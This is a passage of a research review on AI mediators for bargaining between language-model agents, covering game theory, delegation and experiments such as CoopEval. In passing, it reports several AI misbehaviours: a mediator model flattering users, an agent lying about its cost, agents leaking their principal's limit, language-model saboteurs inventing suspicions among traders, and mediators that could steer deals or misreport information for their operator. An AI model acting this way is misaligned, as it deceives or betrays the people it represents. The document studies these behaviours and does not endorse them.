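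Other work on collecting preferences leaves out the incentive to mislead. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) studied pre-mediation, in which a mediator helps each party prepare before the parties meet. Students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. In the first experiment, 20 students spoke to a system built on GPT-4o and 18 spoke to professional mediators, for eight to ten minutes each. The system used separate prompts to infer the student's preferences, write replies, check them and summarise the conversation.

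It inferred preferences more accurately than the professionals, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. Both groups ended with more trust in their mediator and more confidence that everyone could benefit. But no negotiation followed the conversations, so the students had nothing to gain by lying, and the experiment can't show whether the preparation would have led to better deals.

The system also flattered the students, affirming what they said in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the professionals. The students who spoke to it came to see the issues as slightly more important, while those who spoke to a professional came to see them as less important. A mediator that agrees too readily might therefore make a party less willing to compromise. In a second experiment with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans.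 This cut the share of affirming messages to 17%, but trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly.

Language model agents would probably give a mediator both honest and misleading reports. In Liu's tests of agents acting for simulated people, some models revealed their principal's limit in most negotiations, while the Sonnet 5 seller described earlier lied about its cost and lost a profitable sale. A mediator that accepted every report as true would favor agents that exaggerate over those that don't.

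### The price of honest reports

A mediator could try to design its rules so that each side does best by being honest. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that if the two sides' private limits are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part.

The standard example lets the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Write $x$ for the gain from a trade, $v - c$. Small gains are more likely than large ones, with a density of $1 - x$. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be

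$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

The mediator has to leave the buyer enough of this gain that it reports its value honestly. A buyer with a high value could claim a slightly lower one and get the same terms as a buyer who really had that lower value, even though the item is worth more to it. To remove this temptation, the mediator must make a buyer's expected gain rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading.

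Suppose the mediator allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $k$. A buyer with value $v$ then trades with probability $v - k$, so it must expect to gain at least $(v-k)^2/2$. Averaged over all possible buyers, this comes to $(1-k)^3/6$. The seller needs the same amount, so honesty costs $(1-k)^3/3$ in total. The trades that take place produce

$$\int_k^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{(1-k)^2(1+2k)}{6}$$

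If $k$ is zero, the parties need $1/3$ to stay honest but their trades produce only $1/6$, so the mediator would have to find the missing $1/6$ elsewhere. Raising $k$ blocks the least valuable trades and reduces the amount the parties need to stay honest. The two amounts are equal when $1 + 2k = 2(1-k)$, so $k = 1/4$. The average gain is then $9/64$, about 84% of the possible $1/6$, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule without a subsidy does better. About 44% of worthwhile trades, those with the smallest gains, never happen.

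A mediator that proposes the midpoint between two dishonest reports can do equally well. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how rational parties would shade their reports. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value $v$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and a seller with cost $c$ reports $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$, as long as each has some chance of trading. These reports allow a trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer reports about 0.48 and the seller about 0.52, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

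Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents to expect values and costs between 20 and 100. On that scale, the threshold is a gap of 20 between value and cost. The failed sale with a cost of 22.4 and a value of 26.6 had a gap of only 4.2, so even the best mediator of this kind would have had to give it up.

The theorem doesn't apply when the seller's highest possible cost is below the buyer's lowest possible value, because the mediator can then be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In Ríos and colleagues' games, the seller's cost was never above 40 and the buyer's value was never below 60, so a mediator could propose 50 every time without asking either side anything. A mediator could also exceed the 84% limit if agents reported honestly out of habit. But each principal would then gain by telling its agent to exaggerate, so the habit might not last.

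### When the mediator knows only which way to move

Some mediators could ask agents to compare deals instead of asking how much each deal is worth to them. An agent may be unable to put a number on a deal, or unwilling to reveal it, but it can usually tell which of two deals is better. With enough of these comparisons, a mediator can work out the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) calls a source of this information a direction oracle.

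An obvious procedure is for the mediator to weight every party's preferred direction equally and move the proposal a small step in the combined direction. If two parties both want an earlier delivery date, the mediator proposes an earlier one. But if they want exactly opposite changes, these cancel out and the proposal does not change.

In the one-item sale, the seller always wants a higher price and the buyer always wants a lower one, so a mediator that starts from the seller's opening price of 95 stays there. The seller gains 55 and the buyer gains 5. The price is Pareto-efficient and the mediator treats both wishes equally, but whoever chooses the starting proposal determines how the gains are divided.

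Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with two parties choosing a point $x$ between 0 and 1. The first has a cost of $x^2$ and wants 0, while the second has a cost of $(x-1)^2$ and wants 1. Each has a cost of 1 if they disagree. The situation is symmetric, so a fair solution is 1/2, but a mediator that starts at 0.9 stays there.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method based only on directions can always find the Nash solution. If the first party's cost changes from $x^2$ to $x^4$, that party still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator receives the same information. But the Nash solution moves from 0.5 to about 0.6. Their proof uses this kind of change.

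One proposed method gives more weight to whichever party is further from its ideal outcome. If the parties' ideals are 0 and 1, a proposal at 0.9 is 0.9 from the first party's ideal and 0.1 from the second's, so the mediator moves it towards 0. The proposal settles at 1/2 wherever the mediator starts. The method doesn't depend on how strongly each party scores its preferences, so an agent gains nothing by inflating its scores while keeping the same ranking of deals.

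A party could still gain by lying about its ideal price. If the seller states an ideal price of 95 and the buyer states 45, the method settles at 70. If the seller instead claims 135, the result rises to 90. The method also ignores what each party would get without a deal, so a party may have good reason to reject the result.

The method could also require many comparisons. Gupta and colleagues tested it on ten simulated investors choosing a shared portfolio of up to 50 stocks, with between one and 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. More comparisons brought the result closer to the one obtained with exact directions, and larger portfolios needed more comparisons. The simulated investors answered by formula, whereas a language model agent would have to judge each pair of portfolios itself and could make mistakes.

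## What changes when agents hand their decisions to a mediator?

An agent that accepts a deal may still break it. Suppose two agents agree to swap goods, and each must then send its share. Each would be better off keeping its own goods and taking the other's. A mediator that only proposes deals can't prevent this, but a delegated mediator can, because it chooses for any agent that hands over its decision.

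Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes this kind of mediator as a reliable party that acts for its clients according to a protocol it has offered them. The mediator can't force agents to become clients, and those that decline can still act for themselves. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) analysed such mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium*.

### How delegation solves the prisoner's dilemma

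Suppose two agents each have goods worth 1 to themselves and 2 to the other agent. If both send their goods, each ends up with 2. If both keep them, each ends up with 1. If only one sends, it ends up with 0 and the other with 3. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by keeping its goods than by sending them, so two self-interested agents both keep theirs, although both would prefer the swap. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where sending the goods is called cooperating and keeping them is called defecting.

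Now a mediator offers to act for the agents. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. The table shows what an agent gets from each of its choices:

| The other agent | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegates | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If only one agent delegates, the mediator defects for it. That agent gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, the same as if it had defected itself. If both agents delegate, the swap goes ahead and each gets 2. An agent that defected instead of delegating would get only 1, because the mediator would then defect for the other agent.

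Delegating is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both when the other agent delegates, so it is a weakly dominant strategy. An agent needs to trust the mediator to follow its rule, but it doesn't need to trust the other agent or predict what that agent will do.

The rule works because the mediator's cooperation is conditional. If it always cooperated for its clients, an agent facing a client would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by delegating. But an agent that cooperates without delegating gets 0 whenever the other agent is a client.

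The agents also have no reason to abandon the mediator together, because no outcome gives both of them more than 2. Such stability against groups is rare in games without a mediator, but Tennenholtz reports that mediators can achieve it in many more games, including some with more agents. For example, if six agents have interchangeable roles, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff without giving any group of up to three a reason to leave. A mediator's information also affects what it can achieve. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class that can reach fair and efficient outcomes.

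But a good mediator doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both agents are defecting without using the mediator, neither gains by being the only one to delegate, so both can keep defecting.

### Language models that design their own mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models would use such a mediator. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Companies have since released newer models. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points in four games:

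- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are those above.
- **Public goods game:** Three agents each keep one unit or put it in a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. Each agent gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Each agent wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
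- **Trust game:** One agent decides whether to invest more money with the other, which decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the second agent keeps the returns on the larger investment, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

Without help to cooperate, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed to the public good only about a fifth of the time.

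Tewolde and colleagues then tried four aids. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, delegate to a mediator, or sign a contract that attached payments to actions. For mediation, each agent first designed a mediator by stating what the mediator would do for its clients, depending on how many agents delegated. The agents then voted for as many designs as they liked. The design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random, and each agent chose whether to delegate to it. Agents designed and voted on contracts in the same way, but a contract took effect only if everyone signed.

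The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoffs after higher-earning models had replaced lower-earning ones.

| Aid | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not tested |
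| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These are the average payoffs in each game before selection:

| Game | All defect | All cooperate | No aid | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 8.67 |

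The overall lead of contracts comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Such failures matter more with three agents, because a single holdout can stop a mediator that contributes only when everyone delegates. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

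The selection test began with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 rounds, in which models that earned more became more common. This resembles principals switching to agents that make them more money. With no aid, selection eliminated most of the little cooperation that existed, because generous models lost out. With a mediator, models that didn't delegate lost out instead. The weaker models didn't learn anything, so a market that still contains many of them would fall short of the 100% result.

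### When a design fails

Agents don't always design good mediators. For each proposed mediator, Tewolde and colleagues checked that no agent could gain by being the only one not to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the designs passed. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often proposed designs that failed in both of these games, as did Qwen in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game. Voting helped filter out the bad designs, and one good design was often enough for the whole group.

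Passing this test means only that an agent should delegate if the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating was the best choice whatever the others did. No design of this kind can achieve that in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game, because the mediator's only information is how many agents have delegated.

When only one agent delegates in the traveller's dilemma, its best reply is 4 if the other agent names 5, which earns 6, but 2 if the other agent names 2. The mediator has to commit to one number for both cases, so its client would sometimes have done better alone. The investor in the trust game has the same problem, because it should invest only if the other agent will share. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, defecting is always the best choice for an agent acting alone, so the mediator can defect whatever the outsider does.

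### A mediator that doesn't punish outsiders

A mediator that sees the agents' intended actions can give them a stronger guarantee. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose one that works as follows:

1. Every agent submits the action it would take on its own and says whether it wants to delegate.
2. The mediator calculates what each client would get if everyone took the submitted actions.
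3. It looks for other actions for its clients that would leave none of them with less than that.
4. It chooses the option with the highest total for its clients. Agents that didn't delegate take the actions they submitted.

If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma delegate and submit defection, the mediator raises their payoffs from 1 each to 2 each. In the traveller's dilemma, if both delegate and submit 2, it plays 5 for both. With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly, because nothing changes if the other agent doesn't delegate, and the mediator can't leave either agent worse off if it does. With three or more agents, not delegating can be better.

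The guarantee protects aggressive submissions too. If one client submits cooperation and the other defection, their starting payoffs are 0 and 3. No other outcome gives the second client as much as 3, so the mediator leaves the outcome unchanged and the first client gets 0. Each agent therefore does best to submit defection and delegate.

McAleer and colleagues compare their mediator with a punishing one, which also seeks the highest total payoff when everyone delegates. But if any agent stays outside, the punishing mediator uses its clients to hurt that agent as much as possible, even if the clients suffer too. In a game where diners book restaurants, it sends every client to the outsider's restaurant so that there won't be enough tables. The rule in the prisoner's dilemma punishes outsiders without hurting the client, since defecting is already the client's best reply, but in most games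 punishing an outsider also hurts at least one client.

This makes the punishing mediator a risky choice for an agent that isn't sure everyone else will delegate. In experiments with simple programs that learn by trial and error, it matched the Pareto mediator in random games with two agents and two actions, but did worse as either number grew. In another game, two agents could eat apples or clean a river to keep the apples growing. They learned to delegate every time to the Pareto mediator but never learned to delegate to the punishing one, because when one agent tried it, the other usually had not, and both then earned little.

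The Pareto mediator also depends on accurate information about what its clients want. McAleer and colleagues tested this in the restaurant game with ratings from the review site Yelp. When the diners' true tastes matched the predicted ratings, the mediator did nearly as well as a planner that assigned everyone a table. When private tastes mattered more than the ratings, results were still better with the mediator than without one, and much better than with the planner, which often sent people to restaurants they disliked. If the mediator misjudges its clients' tastes, it can leave some of them worse off despite its guarantee, but they can then stop delegating.

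### Changing the payoffs instead

A contract leaves each agent in control of its actions but changes what those actions earn. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 2. An agent that defects against a cooperator now gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does.

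This is a stronger incentive than the mediator provides, because cooperating is now strictly better in every case. But the agents need a form of payment that both value, and a way to observe defection and collect it. Two agents sharing bandwidth may have nothing suitable to pay with, whereas a mediator that controls their requests can work without payments.

Payments can also make payoffs less equal. In the public goods game, contracts brought the average payoff close to the maximum of 1.5, but Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85, less than Claude would have got if everyone had defected. These averages varied widely across the three repetitions, so they don't establish which model gains from contracts. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

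A third party can also promise payments itself that it may never have to make. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and each service is worth half as much if they share it. The mediator promises to pay agent 1 10 units if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 10 units if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 should now choose the fast service whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 should choose the slow one. They never share a service, so the mediator pays nothing.

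This free method works only for outcomes that are already stable once agents expect them, so it can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also lets the mediator decide who gets the better service. Reversing the two promises would give agent 2 the 6 and agent 1 the 4.

### Traders that elect a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* studies delegation in a setting closer to bargaining. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and need the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. The agents negotiate swaps over 200 rounds, and an agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or take the goods without delivering its own.

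The traders elect a mediator design at the start, then choose for each trade whether to delegate to the mediator. When both sides delegate, neither can cheat, and the mediator may carry out the swap on the proposer's terms, split the difference between the two sides' quantities or cancel the trade. When only one side delegates, a separate rule applies, which may also cancel the trade.

The experimenters added programs that always cheat, beginning in round 51. By round 151 there were 16 of them among 34 traders. The table shows the honest traders' average total utility:

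| Set-up | Utility over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Elected mediator | 1,556 |
| Traders can choose new partners | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator with penalties | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish others | 685 |

Contracts did worse here than communication alone, although they had done slightly better than mediators with Tewolde and colleagues' agents. Traders had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, with a penalty of 6 for breaking it, while delegating to the mediator took a single action and cost nothing. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with the mediator and 12,563 with communication alone. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

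The mediator's lead is less certain than the table suggests, because each set-up ran only once. The mediator was already 13% ahead of communication alone in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined. In a later run, the researchers replaced the simple cheats with language model saboteurs, and the honest traders' utility rose by 14%. The study attributes the rise to the extra trading partners, but it could also reflect random variation between runs.

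The researchers then improved the saboteurs' instructions. With the strongest version, saboteurs spread suspicion between honest traders by citing real trades and inventing motives that nobody could check. Utility was 13% lower than with the simple cheats, but trading continued. The researchers didn't test this attack without a mediator, so the results don't show how much protection the mediator gave. The traders had also elected their mediator before any saboteurs arrived, so the saboteurs couldn't elect one that suited them.

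### Who gets what?

These experiments mainly test whether agents cooperate, and only partly how they divide the gains. In all four of Tewolde and colleagues' games, full cooperation gives every agent the same payoff, so the agents need a way to reach that outcome but don't have to argue over who gets more.

Most bargaining problems have many cooperative outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every agent prefers some outcome to a stable outcome of the original game, a mediator can make the preferred outcome stable too. The mediator produces the preferred outcome if everyone delegates and the original stable outcome if anyone doesn't. In the earlier trade of X for Y, the original stable outcome is no trade, and both agents prefer all four deals in the table to no trade. A mediator could therefore support any of the four, including the deal that gives A 50 and B 200 and the one that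 gives A 320 and B 80.

If A and B had to elect a mediator, A would want the second deal and B the first. If each voted only for its own design, chance would decide the winner. Both should then delegate to the winner, since either deal is better than no trade. Electing a mediator would ensure that they trade, but it wouldn't settle how to share the gains.

The Pareto mediator chooses a division because it maximises its clients' total payoff. If A and B both submitted "hand over nothing" and delegated, it would choose the four-for-four swap. McAleer and colleagues note that a designer could use another measure of welfare instead.

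The marketplace comes closest to testing both problems, since its traders negotiate the terms of each swap before deciding whether to delegate. The mediator produced the highest average utility but not the most equal market. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount, was 0.22 with the mediator and 0.07 with the outside regulator. A mediator that carries out trades at the proposed terms stops traders from cheating, but it also enforces the deal when a trader has conceded too much.

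## Does the final deal serve the agents or the mediator's objective?

A mediator can change a deal in three ways. It can find gains that both parties missed, choose among deals that are already efficient, or leave one party with less than it would have won by bargaining alone. Only finding missed gains is neutral between the parties. All three can look the same to an outside observer, because in each case the mediator proposes a deal and both agents accept it.

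### One proposal, four effects

In the earlier trade, A gives B four units of X for $t$ units of Y. An egalitarian mediator proposes $t = 2$, one that maximises the Nash product proposes $t = 3$, and a utilitarian one proposes $t = 4$. Both agents prefer each of these deals to no trade, so they should accept whichever one is proposed, and we can't infer from their consent which objective is right. The choice still matters to B, who gains 160 with the egalitarian mediator and only 80 with the utilitarian one.

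Whether the utilitarian mediator helps B depends on what the agents would have done without it:

| Without a mediator, the agents would have | Change in A's gain | Change in B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to agree | +320 | +80 |
| Swapped two X for two Y | +160 | +40 |
| Traded four X for three Y | +90 | −40 |
| Traded four X for two Y | +180 | −80 |

A veto protects a party only from doing worse than its fallback. If the mediator makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal before the agents have talked, B's fallback is no trade, so B should accept in all four cases, including the two in which it loses. If the mediator waits until the agents have a deal to fall back on, B can refuse whenever it would lose.

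Even a mediator that only looks for missed gains usually has to choose how to divide them. After the two-for-two swap, a proposal of $t = 3$ would also remove the waste, but it would divide the new gains differently, giving A 70 more and B 80 more.

Moving from $t = 3$ to $t = 4$ raises the total, but only by making B worse off, so a higher total doesn't prove that the mediator found anything the agents had missed.

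Erdogan and colleagues' mediator reached near-maximum totals when it knew everyone's values, but the deals with the highest totals split the gains unevenly. Based on the values used to build the 30 markets, these deals give B 10% of the gains in ten markets, 20% in ten and 40% in ten. A mediator that reached the maximum every time would have given B 23% on average.

Erdogan and colleagues compare the mediator with direct talks only by total gains, so we can't tell whether B would have done better without it. B had something to lose, since exact values had helped GPT-6 Sol agents in B's position win more in direct talks. Direct talks also lost some gains even though an agent had already proposed the better trade. A mediator that brings back the earlier offer is choosing between deals the agents already know about.

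### The case for steering

The best defence of a mediator that steers agents towards a deal is that B has no special claim to what it would have won without the mediator. In the experiments described earlier, that result depended on who spoke first, how many messages the rules allowed and which model each principal had. If B's principal has the stronger model, a mediator that moves the deal towards A may only be cancelling an advantage that B's principal paid for.

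The agents also keep some control because they can reject a proposal and may be able to choose the mediator. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, agents elected a mediator and could see its full plan before deciding whether to delegate. When agents have that choice, a mediator that often proposes poor deals should lose clients. If direct talks would have failed, even a lopsided proposal leaves both principals better off.

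Each of these protections can fail. A veto does little to protect an agent that accepts almost anything, as some models do. Who proposes a deal can matter too. Yang and Nyarko cite 1991 work by Ross and Stillinger as evidence that people judge terms more favourably when a neutral third party suggests them than when the other side does. If language model agents have the same tendency, B might accept a deal from a mediator that it would have refused from A.

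Electing the mediator doesn't settle the split between A and B. In many markets the agents wouldn't get a vote, because the company that runs the market would supply the mediator.

Principals may also want things that a better deal does not give them. Yang and Nyarko describe a 2026 study of more than 200 people who could have a model advise them or negotiate in their place. Participants got better outcomes when the model negotiated, but they preferred the adviser, which left them in control.

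### The case that the mediator takes over

The opposing view is that a steering mediator substitutes its designer's objective for the agents' own. Each agent's instructions are to get as much as it can for its principal, not to maximise the total gain, the Nash product or the smallest gain. Whoever writes the mediator's prompt picks one of these three objectives, and that choice changes B's gain by up to 80 even though A, B and the goods stay the same.

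The designer may also have a stake in the deal. Suppose a marketplace runs the mediator and takes 10% of every sale price. In the sale with limits of 40 and 100, the marketplace earns 7 if the price is 70 and 9.90 if it is 99. A mediator built to raise the marketplace's income would propose 99. The seller would make more than at 70, and the buyer would still gain 1, so both should accept.

Some designs for mobile networks already favour the operator or the mediator. Chergui and colleagues set agents' opening requests mostly below their estimated needs to save the operator energy. *Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace in network capacity, scores an agent's trustworthiness partly by whether it chooses the mediator's recommended proposal. This part of the score is 0 if it does and 1 if it chooses any other proposal, which *Agoran* interprets as resistance to convergence. Other parts cover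 whether the choice is valid and how well it fits the agent's stated objective. If B's agent held out for $t = 3$ when the mediator recommended $t = 4$, it would be penalised for disagreeing even though it was serving its principal.

Steering is partly defensible because bargaining without a mediator also has a designer, who decides who speaks first and what each side knows, and those rules can move the split just as far. The operator's aim may also be legitimate. If one company owns both agents and pays the energy bill, its objective doesn't replace anyone else's. Steering becomes a problem when the agents have separate principals, or when the principals don't know what the mediator is maximising.

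Lawyers also debate whether a digital service can owe its users a duty of loyalty. Yang and Nyarko call their mediator an "information fiduciary", meaning a third party that people can trust with private information because it isn't allowed to use that information against them. They cite Khan and Pozen (2019), who object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and Tuch (2021), who replies that the law already governs people who owe duties to several principals. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for their own mediator, which served two people in one transaction and made no money from what they told it. The objection applies more strongly to the marketplace that earns a commission.

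Steering is easiest to defend when an agent can refuse and still keep the deal it could have reached without the mediator, and when its principal knew the mediator's objective in advance. The post-settlement mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment comes close to meeting the first condition. A mediator that speaks first doesn't meet it if refusing leaves the agents with no trade.

### How a suggestion can enforce itself

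A mediator with no formal power can still have a lot of influence. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, the economist Roger Myerson explains why with a small game in which two people see 20 dollars on the ground and each decides whether to claim it or leave.

If only one person claims the money, that person gets it. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1 dollar. Either person can be the one who claims, as long as both expect it. If neither knows what to expect, the stable result is for each to claim with probability 20/21, and the cost of fighting then cancels out the prize on average.

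Now an arbitrator names one of them. The named person can claim the money confidently, and the other does better by leaving than by fighting. This raises the pair's expected total from 0 to 20, but all of it goes to the named person. If the arbitrator tossed a coin to decide whom to name, each would have an expected payoff of 10.

This works only if both people agree on who has the right to decide and when the decision is final. Otherwise the loser will ask for another arbitrator. If a marketplace builds in a mediator and names it in both agents' prompts, it would easily meet this condition.

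The arbitrator can select only an outcome that is stable once people expect it. A mediator therefore can't persuade B to accept a deal worse than its fallback. But when the fallback is no trade, the mediator can lead the agents to expect any of the four deals in the original table.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that the power to choose a focal point may be profitable for the arbitrator. People can limit this power by accepting the arbitrator's authority only while it follows certain rules, but they have to notice when it breaks them. That is hard for a principal who sees only the finished deal, not the alternatives.

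A mediator can also gain by limiting its own power. A seller who must pay to improve a product before the mediator chooses the price won't do so if they expect the mediator to favour the buyer. A marketplace therefore has a commercial reason to fix and publish its mediator's objective in advance.

### Can a neutral mediator be believed?

Mediators also pass on information, and neutrality can make them less believable. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) shows this with a model of countries on the brink of war, but the argument applies to a sale too.

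Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and can make one offer. The seller's cost is either 40 or 75, with equal probability, and the seller accepts any price that covers it. Offering 40 earns the buyer 60 half the time, or 30 on average, while offering 75 always earns 25. The buyer therefore offers 40, and the sale fails whenever the seller's cost is 75.

A mediator has an estimate of the seller's cost that is right 80% of the time. If it reports the estimate honestly, the buyer should offer 40 after a low report and 75 after a high one. Sales then succeed 90% of the time, and the buyer's average gain rises to 36.5.

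But a mediator whose only objective is a deal would do better by always reporting a high cost, since an offer of 75 never fails. The same is true of a mediator that maximises total gains, because after a low estimate, an offer of 75 saves the one sale in five that an offer of 40 would lose. A sensible buyer knows this, ignores the mediator and goes back to offering 40. The buyer can believe a mediator that shares its interest in a low price, because that mediator would recommend 75 only when it estimated that the seller's cost was high.

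A buyer that trusts the mediator does worse. If it believes a mediator that always reports a high cost, every sale succeeds and the average total gain rises from 30 without a mediator to 42.5, but the buyer's own average gain falls from 30 to 25. An experimenter who measured only agreement and total gains would miss the buyer's loss and call this mediator a success.

Kydd's examples come from diplomacy. In 1982 the American mediator Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, had an envoy warn Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Argentina's leader didn't believe it. In 1999 Serbia accepted NATO's terms after Russia, which was friendlier to Serbia, warned of a ground invasion. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat mattered little.

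The model covers only this one task and leaves out mediators that draft proposals or offer rewards. Bias doesn't help with every task. Kydd, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator needs moderate preferences of its own to build trust between two parties. A mediator that favours one side, or cares only about cooperation, fails. One with a limited bias can still succeed if it wants to keep a reputation for honesty.

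Other work suggests that credibility depends on more than which side the mediator favors. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies face worse consequences for deception because their media are more likely to expose it. Carnevale and Choi argue in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

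Records that both principals can inspect might act as a check on a language model mediator, much as a free press would. Without such a check, an agent should be wary when a mediator rewarded for closing deals tells it that the other side won't change its offer.

### When agents disagree about fairness

A mediator's choice of objective matters most when the agents' own fairness principles conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied such conflict with a game in which two agents choose between options B and S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently.

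The utilitarian rule picks B because its total payoff is 5, compared with 4 for S. The egalitarian rule picks S. A coin toss that both agents can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for the highest Nash product, 4.5. Each agent can therefore defend a different outcome with an impartial principle.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately by trial and error, then paired them. Agents that had learned to follow the same principle did slightly worse with a new partner than with the partner they had trained with, while agents that followed different principles did much worse. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer outcome for cheating and punished it.

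The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its list. In the option game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no principle in common.

But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either principle ended up following whichever one its rigid partner insisted on. If A's agent in the trade of X for Y accepts only the highest total and B's accepts any reasonable principle, they will settle on $t = 4$. Principals therefore have a reason to send rigid agents, but two rigid agents may reach no deal.

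This is a strong argument for a mediator, since a shared principle may be better for both parties than deadlock. But that doesn't make the principle neutral, and rigid agents could still argue about which mediator to use. The agents in these experiments were not language models, and they knew each other's payoffs exactly. Language model agents might talk through such a disagreement, or they might be better at finding a principle that suits whoever they represent.

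### Does a waiting mediator spoil the talks?

A mediator can affect a deal before it says anything. Economists who study wage disputes call one version of this the chilling effect, in which parties concede less when they expect an arbitrator to step in.

Suppose a seller is asking for 90 and a buyer is offering 50. If talks fail, an arbitrator will impose the midpoint, 70. If the seller first comes down to 80, the imposed price falls to 65. A higher offer from the buyer would likewise raise the imposed price, so both have a reason to hold firm.

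A mediator that ignores the offers and uses the parties' true values removes this penalty, but its objective still affects the talks. If A knows that a utilitarian mediator will propose $t = 4$ when talks fail, A can expect a gain of 320 by waiting. It should accept $t = 3$, which gives it 230, only if waiting would reduce its gain by at least 90. The agents may then agree on $t = 4$ without the mediator stepping in, because of what they expect it to propose.

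Experiments with people support the basic worry. In a 1992 study by Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel, disputes were much more common when an arbitrator would settle them than when pairs who failed to agree got nothing. Making the arbitrator choose one side's final offer, a rule meant to discourage extreme positions, didn't reduce disputes. These arbitrators could impose a result, so the effect may be weaker with a mediator whose proposals either side can reject.

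Mediating after a deal avoids part of the problem, because the parties have to agree before the mediator arrives. But it also gives them a better fallback, and Yang and Nyarko cite two studies suggesting that this may make people less willing to share information. No published experiment appears to test whether language model agents bargain differently when they expect a mediator.

### What the mediator experiments can show

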